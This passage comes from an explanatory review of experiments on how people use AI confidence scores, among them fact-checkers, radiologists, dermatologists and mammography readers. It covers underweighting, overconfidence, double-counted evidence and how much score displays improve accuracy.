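These participants had noticed the score, since they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. But they still overruled the AI too often when it was confident.

### Five policies for using the score

The researchers used their estimate of V(x) to design several policies for using the AI. In September 2024 they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. Two used selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

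| Policy | What the person sees | Scores at which the AI decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The share of all statements that are true (65%) | None | 68.9% |
| Exact score | The AI's probability for each statement | None | 72.3% |
| Stoplight | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | None | 72.5% |
| Selective automation without a score | The share of the remaining statements that are true (57%) | 39% or lower, 68% or higher | 74.7% |
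| Selective automation with a score | The AI's probability for each remaining statement | Below 33%, above 69% | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's exact confidence score raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over showing no score, so they did not ignore it. They still did slightly worse than the AI alone. The best policy gave people only the cases where the AI was not confident. On those cases, showing the score raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

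The stoplight policy sorts the AI's scores into three ranges and reports the average of each. Participants saw these averages as numbers, though a working system could show them as red, yellow and green. This display worked as well as the exact score because V(x) is close to a straight line within each range, so accuracy at the average score nearly equals the average accuracy across the range. The result doesn't prove that people treat all high scores alike, since even someone who copies the AI gives the same answer at 75% as at 95%.

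At least 7.7% of participants' mistakes came from poor use of the AI's score. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that combined each participant's reported probability with the AI's. When the researchers pooled everyone who had seen the exact score, the classifier was right on 75.3% of the statements, compared with 73.3% for the participants. It therefore removed about 2.1 of the 26.7 percentage points of error, or 7.7%. This share is a minimum because participants knew everything the classifier used and perhaps more.

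The better the AI, the more accuracy people lose by underweighting its probabilities. The researchers estimated what would happen if the probabilities came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. People who saw its probabilities and made every decision would be right on only 83.0%. Selective automation would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the cases. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024.

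### Distrust and overconfidence

People may underweight a score because they distrust the AI or are overconfident in their own evidence. In the earlier odds example, the AI gives a claim a 90% probability of being true, the operator's own evidence gives it a 70% probability of being false, and multiplying the odds gives a 79% probability that it is true.

Economists often describe errors in this calculation by raising each set of odds to a power:

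odds of "true" = (AI's odds)^b × (own odds)^c

The ideal operator has b = c = 1. A power below 1 moves the odds closer to even, as if the evidence were weaker than it is, and a power above 1 moves them further from even.

| Operator | Calculation | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 × 3/7 | 79% |
| Distrusts the AI | 9^0.3 × 3/7 | 45% |
| Overconfident in own evidence | 9 × (3/7)^3 | 41% |

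Both mistaken operators answer "false" and overrule the AI, so V(x) cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from overconfidence in one's own evidence. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the probabilities the operators report, if the evidence varies enough. With no evidence of their own, a distrustful operator reports 66%, while an overconfident one reports the AI's full 90%. When the AI's score is an uninformative 50%, the distrustful operator correctly reports 30%, while the overconfident one reports 7%.

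Agarwal and colleagues used this difference. To measure how strong participants' own evidence was, they checked how often statements were true at each probability reported by participants who had seen no score. Then, for participants who had seen the score, they estimated how much their reports changed with their own evidence and how much with the AI's. The method assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, and that seeing a score affects a person's own evidence only through its effect on measured effort.

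The main cause was overconfidence. Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence (c = 1.6 in the formula above) and only slightly too little to the AI's probability (b = 0.8). Someone with these weights would put the claim in the example at about 60%, so they would agree with the AI but with much less certainty than the evidence warrants.

The researchers also calculated that removing the remaining distrust would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and removing the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it relies on the assumptions just described. But the raw reports also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants in the July experiment called definitely false were true.

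### Radiologists and chest X-rays

An earlier experiment with professionals led to a different conclusion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released as a working paper in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and reported the probability that each patient had certain conditions. Along with the X-ray, they saw probabilities from an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

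The researchers judged each answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Some participants read the same X-rays with and without the AI's help, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the score changed each one's opinion.

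Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. The trade article *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (DHInsights, 2023) therefore put it too strongly when it reported that radiologists "will ignore advice that conflicts with their views".

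The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and reduced it among those who would have been confident that the condition was absent.

Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. They may miss chances to improve their decisions, but any decision they do change as a result will be better. Agarwal and colleagues therefore considered another error, in which radiologists treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both are based on the same image.

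For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, which triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 25%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 25%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence will triple the odds again and reach 50%, which might be enough to order an unnecessary test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the theoretical case that an informative AI can worsen decisions when people overlook the overlap between its information and their own.

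The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers combined this double counting with too little weight on the AI. The fact-checking paper gives their weights as 0.26 for the AI's odds and 0.87 for their own. With those weights, a radiologist in the example of the disputed claim would put the probability of "true" at 46% and overrule the AI. The ideal weights are both 1, so the radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's far too little, the reverse of what the fact-checkers did.

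The economists suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is plausible but untested, since the two experiments differed in much more than expertise. The fact-checkers were explicitly told that the score was calibrated. The radiologists' training covered how the AI was developed, how well it had performed, and 50 examples of its output, so they had less reason than the fact-checkers to take a particular percentage at face value.

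### Advice from a source of unknown accuracy

People often receive AI advice without a stated probability and with little idea of how good the advice is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this situation. DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here means how a source's messages depend on the truth. The 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and reported the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

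The AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, but they would have gained much more by copying the AI, which was right on 76.3% of the photographs. They underweighted the advice to different degrees, and changed their estimates most when it contradicted a firm opinion. When the AI said that a person was more likely than not to be over 21, people who had put the chance at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had put it just below 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points.

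The AI gave the "over 21" message for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so the message should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. That would raise a participant's estimate from 2.5% to only 6.6%, but from 45% to 69%. By this calculation, participants with firm opinions gave the AI too much weight, and those with weak opinions gave it too little. The large revisions by participants with firm opinions may still have been sensible, because people who report near-certainty are often wrong and may know it.

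Half of the participants learned at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and saw its success rates for each age group with every piece of advice. The rest had no such information, and without it there is no single correct way to revise an opinion. Yet the two groups responded to the advice in much the same way. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the other group estimated it at 67%.

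### Confident accusations of lying

One experiment seems to show people rejecting an AI more as its confidence rises. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether short personal stories were true or lies. A simulated lie detector gave its verdict on a scale from "deceptive" to "truthful", with greater confidence nearer the ends. Some participants learned that it was 54% accurate and others that it was 89%. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

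The more confidently the AI accused someone of lying, the further participants' verdicts were from the AI's. The researchers describe this as an aversion to highly confident predictions. But the distance can grow even if participants move towards the AI. Someone who always answered 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 would be 5 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 45 points from a confident one at 5, without having reacted to either.

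Adding the reported distances to the midpoint of each confidence range gives participants' approximate verdicts when the AI made an accusation. The scale runs from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly the truth).

| AI's confidence in the accusation | AI's verdict | Participants' verdict, 54% accurate AI | Participants' verdict, 89% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Poorly confident | 35 | 51 | 47 |
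| Moderately confident | 25 | 46 | 40 |
| Confident | 15 | 42 | 40 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |

Participants with the 89% accurate AI became more suspicious as its accusations grew more confident, but their verdicts fell by about 22 points while the AI's fell by 40. They underweighted the AI's confidence, or at least had a muted response to it, rather than preferring to do the opposite of what a confident AI recommends.

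A muted response was partly justified, because Loconte and colleagues had assigned the confidence levels at random. A "very confident" accusation was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one. Half of the stories were lies, so when the 54% accurate AI called a story a lie, there was a 46% chance that the story was true, whatever the AI's stated confidence. Participants' verdicts in that group stayed close to 46. With the 89% accurate AI, that chance was 11%, and participants were much too lenient at every confidence level.

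That leniency made participants' verdicts worse. Their verdicts with the better AI had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI tended to depart further from it, which fits the fact-checkers' overconfidence. Reluctance to call someone a liar may also have contributed, since participants departed further from the AI's accusations of lying than from its verdicts of "truthful".

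### When underweighting is reasonable

An operator who has no evidence that a score is calibrated has good reason to discount it. Suppose an operator thinks outputs marked 90% are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. For this operator, such an output has a 70% chance of being right, the average of the two, which leaves the operator undecided about the disputed claim. A researcher who knew the score was calibrated would see the operator treating odds of 9 as 9^0.39, or 7/3, and might call this distrust an error, but it was correct given what the operator knew.

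Experience should reduce such doubts only if the operator learns which outputs were right, and how quickly it does so depends on what the operator suspects. Suppose 9 of the first 10 outputs marked 90% are right. That result is about 40 times as likely if such outputs are right 90% of the time as if they are right 50% of the time, but only about 3 times as likely as if they are right 70% of the time. An operator can therefore soon rule out a worthless score, but needs many more cases to detect a moderately inflated one.

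Designers could try to offset underweighting by exaggerating the scores, but this would give operators a reason to distrust them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that their fact-checkers' accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7% if people kept responding to the exaggerated scores as they had to unexaggerated ones. Once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration had removed useful differences between cases.

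People also have good reason to give an AI's probability less weight when its evidence overlaps with their own. In the example of the faint shadow, the radiologist should not have changed the estimate at all, so giving the AI less weight would have made the mistake smaller. This reason did not apply to the fact-checkers, because their evidence overlapped little with GPT-4o's.

They also knew about the score, and on average they gave it nearly the weight it deserved. They overruled it because they trusted their own research too much, and better proof of the AI's calibration would not correct that. They remained overconfident even after seeing the right answer to each of a few dozen statements.

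## How do clinicians respond to confidence displays?

Clinicians have medical training and are responsible for the decision, so they could treat a confidence score differently from the online participants in most experiments. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's probabilities only about a quarter of the ideal weight, while the fact-checkers came much closer to the ideal. Other medical studies offer some evidence on whether this caution is typical, but several recorded only whether clinicians followed the AI's advice. We can't tell from those results how clinicians respond to a confidence display, because they can reject advice without having seen a score.

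### Confidence in the diagnosis and trust in the AI

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, its reasons, the parts of the image behind those reasons, and its confidence. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 66% alone to 72% with the diagnosis and 73% with all the information. The second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

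In the third phase, the clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses at 7.82 on average when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. The display may not have caused this gap, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the AI's confidence at random, and images that are hard for an AI may well be hard for dermatologists too. In the second phase, the clinicians diagnosed the same images without knowing how certain the AI was, and their average ratings were 7.54 and 7.47, respectively. The gap was therefore 0.07 points without the display and 0.13 with it, so the display could account for only about 0.06 points. The larger gap was statistically significant and the smaller one was not, but that does not establish that the two gaps differ.

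Clinicians trusted the AI's decisions about equally whether it was confident or uncertain, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96. Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis. Across both phases with AI help, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. The clinicians seem to have judged the AI mainly by their own opinion of the image. However, we can't tell from the trust ratings whether they changed more diagnoses when the AI was uncertain.

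*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found a clearer response to low confidence. In the study, 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified the first 10 images without help and saw the AI's diagnosis for the next 10. For the remaining 30 they also saw the probability of each diagnosis, and for the last 20 of those the suspected location of the tumour. The AI was right 81% of the time.

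When the AI's top probability was below 90%, the clinicians agreed with it less, trusted it less and took longer than when they saw a diagnosis without probabilities. Agreement fell by only 0.19 points and trust by only 0.16, on a scale that ran up to 5. When the top probability was 90% or more, neither agreement nor trust changed detectably. The paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust from high scores, but the increase in the analysis was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

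This resembles the vehicle experiment, in which students took more care when advice had the lower label. The evidence is weaker here because Rezaeian and colleagues did not vary confidence at random either. Every clinician completed the stages in the same order, and the low-scoring images may have been harder.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores made the clinicians over-reliant and therefore less accurate, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They report a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high scores as significant (p = 0.020) and a fall of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). Both can be true only if the estimate for low scores is about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores. For trust, agreement and time, the two estimates are about equally precise. Swapping the p-values would make the accuracy estimates about equally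 precise too, so the paper probably has them the wrong way round. If so, the clinicians were less accurate on low-scoring images, perhaps only because those images were harder, and there is no evidence that high scores did harm.

Clinicians who agree with a wrong AI output may still be following its confidence score. In a smaller test, reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications. But the researchers had deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty, and an expert who accepted one of those was following the score. The score may have prevented some errors and caused others, but the test can't show this because no experts worked without it.

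### A percentage beside a yes-or-no flag

Many medical systems display a score and also turn it into an alert. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied how 19 veterinary radiologists used scores and alerts together. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a percentage for every finding, and a red triangle appeared if it was 60 or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, while the other eight had to give a provisional answer first.

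The fixed threshold worked almost like an experiment, even though the researchers did not vary the percentages. X-rays scored 59% and 60% should look much alike, so a sudden change in the radiologists' answers at that point suggests that they were responding to the triangle.

| AI's percentage | Triangle | Reported as present, AI seen from the start | Reported as present, provisional answer first |
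|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Some of this rise probably came from the X-rays. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after they saw the AI's output, yet their reports also rose at the threshold. Using a model that allows for a gradual increase with the percentage, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the sudden jump at 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI from the start and 11 for those who answered first. The difference of 13 points is a reasonable estimate of how much the triangle influenced the radiologists who saw the AI from the start.

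These radiologists were using the score crudely, since one extra percentage point should hardly matter. They may also have responded to finer differences in the score, because they reported 71% of all flagged findings but 48% of those just above the threshold. However, findings with higher scores probably also had clearer X-rays, which could explain some of that gap.

The clinicians had good reason not to take the percentages literally. The instructions warned that the percentages might not match actual frequencies, and they didn't. Every flagged finding had a percentage of at least 60, but only 52% of these findings were judged present by at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the images. Fogliato and colleagues had also chosen X-rays on which those experts often disagreed.

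The triangle had less effect when a finding was critical. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it fits the idea that people check more carefully themselves when more is at stake.

### Expertise and resistance to advice

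The radiologists who answered first changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reluctance among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers varied whether the AI's advice was right, but not how confident the AI was.

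Dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of about 5,350, which matches the improvement of one percentage point that Küper and colleagues report. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

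These dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer, even when it was right, and when they did switch, they were not good at telling right advice from wrong. A confidence score that distinguished the two might have helped them choose better, but only if they were willing to switch more often. Dermatologists with more medical experience relied on the AI less.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, a 2025 paper on an AI for diagnosing eye disease, also reports that experts changed their decisions less often than trainees. When they disagreed with the AI's first choice, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions and experts changed 42.6%. These rates are much higher than the dermatologists', so no single figure describes how readily clinicians accept advice. Changing fewer decisions is also not better in itself, because an expert who keeps a wrong diagnosis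 has gained nothing from the AI.

Resistance to the AI's estimates protected the more senior doctors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026). Twenty radiology residents, doctors in specialist training, read 15 invented written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with a percentage labelled "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. For each case, residents saw at random either an estimate that agreed with expert opinion or one that contradicted it.

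| Residents | Right management, AI estimate correct | Right management, AI estimate wrong | Median confidence in correct estimates (out of 5) | Median confidence in wrong estimates (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77% | 45% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced (10) | 91% | 89% | 5 | 1 |

On malignant cases, a falsely reassuring estimate cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

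The advanced residents' ratings show that they read the percentage estimates, compared them with their own judgement and dismissed the wrong ones. Their accuracy alone could not show this, because it would look the same if they had never read the estimates. They may have gained almost nothing from the correct ones, but this is hard to know without a group that worked unaided.

The experiment varied whether the AI was right. Wrong estimates differed from correct ones by at least 33 percentage points and came with a misleading interpretation, so the results do not show how residents would respond to the same diagnosis at 65% and at 95%.

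An August 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* directly examined a language model's confidence. The news site AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that 10 readers at a South Korean hospital interpreted 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans, first alone and then with a model's suggested diagnosis and rationale. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a company blog post about the study, one of two models, chosen at random, assisted them. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time. The older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time.

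Readers were more likely to interact adequately with the model when it was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). Adequate interaction seems to mean accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. If the chance of it were 50%, the first ratio would raise it to 79% and the second to 67%. Confidence made less difference among experts, with a further odds ratio of 0.79. If this figure applies to each step up in expertise, one step would reduce the ratio for confidence from 3.82 to about 3.0, so experts would still have done better when the model was confident.

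That does not prove that the readers used the model's confidence. Both accounts describe suggestions and rationales, but neither mentions a score on the screen. The researchers also did not assign confidence at random. The model is probably right more often when it is confident, and accepting a right diagnosis may be easier than detecting a wrong one. Readers could therefore do better with confident suggestions even if they did not know how confident the model was.

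The model's rationales may have acted as an informal confidence display. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a rare tumour, a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, as a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the error. Expertise reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

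### Mammograms that only the AI flagged

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial conducted in daily practice at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI independently examined mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. At that stage they could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

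A later analysis of 54,991 of these women, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, shows how the outcome depended on who had raised the alarm:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
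| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

In the discussion, radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist, even though recalled women in the AI-only group were more than six times as likely to have cancer. They also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and only 9 of those 360 had cancer. Radiologists would produce this pattern if they gave the AI too little weight, both when it flagged a woman and when it stayed below its threshold.

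A low recall rate can have causes other than distrust of the AI. By definition, two radiologists had already judged the AI-only mammograms normal, which is evidence against cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also reports the researchers' suggestion that these images may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Radiologists who look for a sign and cannot see it may decline to recall the woman even if they trust the AI.

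The difference in cancer rates doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the radiologists recalled every woman whose cancer risk seemed above 2%, regardless of who or what had flagged her. That rule would still produce very different cancer rates if the AI-only group contained a few striking cancers among many doubtful images and the other group contained mostly borderline cases. The trial also could not count the cancers among the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and who were not recalled after discussion, because they had no further tests. If few of them had cancer, the radiologists were right not to recall them. The researchers planned to check for cancers that appeared before the next screening.

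The AI's score was not a probability, which gave the radiologists another reason for caution. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of cancer. The AI flagged every mammogram that scored 53.4 or more, but the trial found cancer in only 217 of the 3,002 women it flagged, or about 7%. Still, even a score near the threshold could be worth following up. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a 49-year-old woman whose score was 54 and who had invasive cancer, though neither radiologist had flagged her.

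Radiologists can also shift their judgments substantially towards an AI's. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without an AI's image marks and scores.

| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 84% | 33% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Radiologists with AI | 78% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
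| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

With the AI's help, the radiologists became better at separating cancers from healthy tissue. They also became more reluctant to flag anything, as their threshold for doing so moved nearly halfway to the AI's. They missed 84 cancers with the AI, up from 61 without it. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but was too strict for a set in which half of the women had it. The marks and scores appeared together, so either could have caused the shift.

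### Telling the kinds of disregard apart

The veterinary study gives the best evidence of crude use, and the ultrasound study suggests that clinicians can respond to a low score without becoming more accurate. Underweighting is harder to establish because only the chest X-ray experiment compared clinicians' use of the AI's probabilities with a calculated ideal. The Swedish recall rates are consistent with underweighting but have other explanations. Neither diagnoses nor trust ratings can show whether clinicians never noticed the score or read it and disregarded it.

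Researchers could test the effect of confidence scores by keeping the AI's real scores and deciding at random, for each image, whether the clinician sees the score or only the diagnosis. They could then compare decisions on equally difficult images at every level of confidence. This design would be better than assigning confidence levels at random, which would also isolate their effect but would make them meaningless, as in the lie-detection experiment. A clinician who noticed this would be right to ignore them.

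## When people follow the score, do they decide better?

Outside medicine, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested the effect of showing people an AI's real confidence scores. In each case, the 72 online participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their own prediction or adopt the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence score, which the researchers had checked for calibration and expressed as a frequency, such as 8 times out of 10. All participants learned the right answer after each of 20 practice cases and 40 test cases.

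### More trust in confident outputs, but no more right answers

Participants who saw the AI's confidence score adopted predictions scored above 80% much more often, and seemed to adopt those below 60% less often, while participants who did not see it adopted predictions about equally often at every level of confidence. The pattern held even among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

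Yet the score made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the final accuracy of the people and AI together at 73%. Earlier experiments with automated aids had often found no difference either, but this experiment also measured how well people did alone at each level of AI confidence, which suggests a reason.

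Cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, though the gap was smallest where the AI was unsure. A low score gave them reason to doubt the AI's answer, but they had no better answer to replace it with. When the AI was confident, participants seldom disagreed with it, so trusting it more changed few answers. Xu and colleagues later observed the same overlap in difficulty between people and GPT-5-mini.

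An invented example shows how little such a person can gain. Suppose they switch to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements without a score. With one, they switch in 70% of disagreements when the AI is confident and 30% when it is unsure.

| Per 100 cases | AI confident | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 95 | 56 |
| Person's first answer right | 81 | 52 |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 16 | 22 |
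| Disagreements in which the person is right | 2 | 18 |
| Final answers right, no score | 88 | 54 |
| Final answers right, with score | 90.8 | 53.2 |

The person's reliance now follows the score closely, but average accuracy rises only from 71% to 72%. A study comparing two groups of 36 people could easily miss a gain that small.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told these participants that they knew something the AI did not. This did not change how often participants adopted the AI's predictions. The extra fact added little, since the model without it was right 83% of the time on ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full model.

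If overlapping errors were the problem, people should do better on tasks where their errors differ from the AI's. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They had 1,626 people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In every condition, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. That gain came from the AI's answers and scores together, so it does not show how much the scores contributed.

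### Better and worse AIs

The value of a confidence display also depends on which AI produces it. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each participant worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned the right one. About half saw only the AI's top choice. The rest saw every category the AI rated as possible, with darker green marking higher confidence.

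| AI's accuracy | Effect of the display on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | +56% | −23% |
| Similar to people | +41% | No reliable difference |
| Better than people | −30% | +14% |

For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, these changes would lower accuracy to about 70% with the worst AI and raise it to 77% with the best. With the best AI, participants who saw the display switched less often but were more accurate, which suggests they made better choices about when to switch. With the worst AI, they switched more often and were less accurate.

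Poor calibration may explain the harm, since the least accurate AI also had the worst-calibrated scores. But Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which participants given only the top choice did not see. Those alternatives might have helped or misled people regardless of their confidence scores.

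On average, participants improved on their first answers in every group, even with the worst AI. The confidence display reduced this improvement but did not eliminate it. In an earlier experiment, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), the same researchers showed 132 people the green display from the start of each case. Participants again did better with each of the three AIs than without help. Their accuracy came close to a demanding benchmark, which counts a case as right if either the person or the AI would have got it right.

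The researchers suggest that this result was unusually good because people are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to state their own confidence, and saw the right answer after every photograph. But everyone who received the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the result does not show that the scores caused the improvement.

### Scores that separate right answers from wrong ones

To isolate the quality of the score, researchers have to hold the AI's accuracy constant. Li and Steyvers did this in the coloured-dot experiment described earlier. Their theory also gives a standard for judging the results. If a person is right with probability h on every kind of case, and adopts the AI's answer only when its score s reaches a cutoff s*, then:

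final accuracy = h × P(s < s*) + P(AI is right and s ≥ s*)

The last column of the table applies their version of this formula to someone who uses the best possible cutoff and is right 55% of the time before advice, which was the participants' average.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its score | Participants' final accuracy | Accuracy with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
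| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Participants obtained most of the available benefit. They could even exceed the figures in the last column, because they also had some idea of which animations they had found easy. At 0.76, a typical value for a language model answering factual questions, the score helped little. A person using the best cutoff would gain about five points over accepting every answer, and participants gained about three points over the AI alone. Displays often fail to help, perhaps partly because ordinary scores contain too little information.

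*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the confidence score is misleading. The 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles, and a label described its confidence as high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

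Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a matching label, but by only 2 points after advice with a misleading one. The researchers call the matching labels "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well the labels separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

Participants plainly did not ignore the labels. The odds ratios that Fregosi and colleagues report imply roughly the following:

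| AI's answer | Label | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High | About a third of those who had been right gave up their answer |
| Wrong | Low | About one in eight of those who had been right gave up their answer |
| Right | High | Somewhat more than a third of those who had been wrong stayed wrong |
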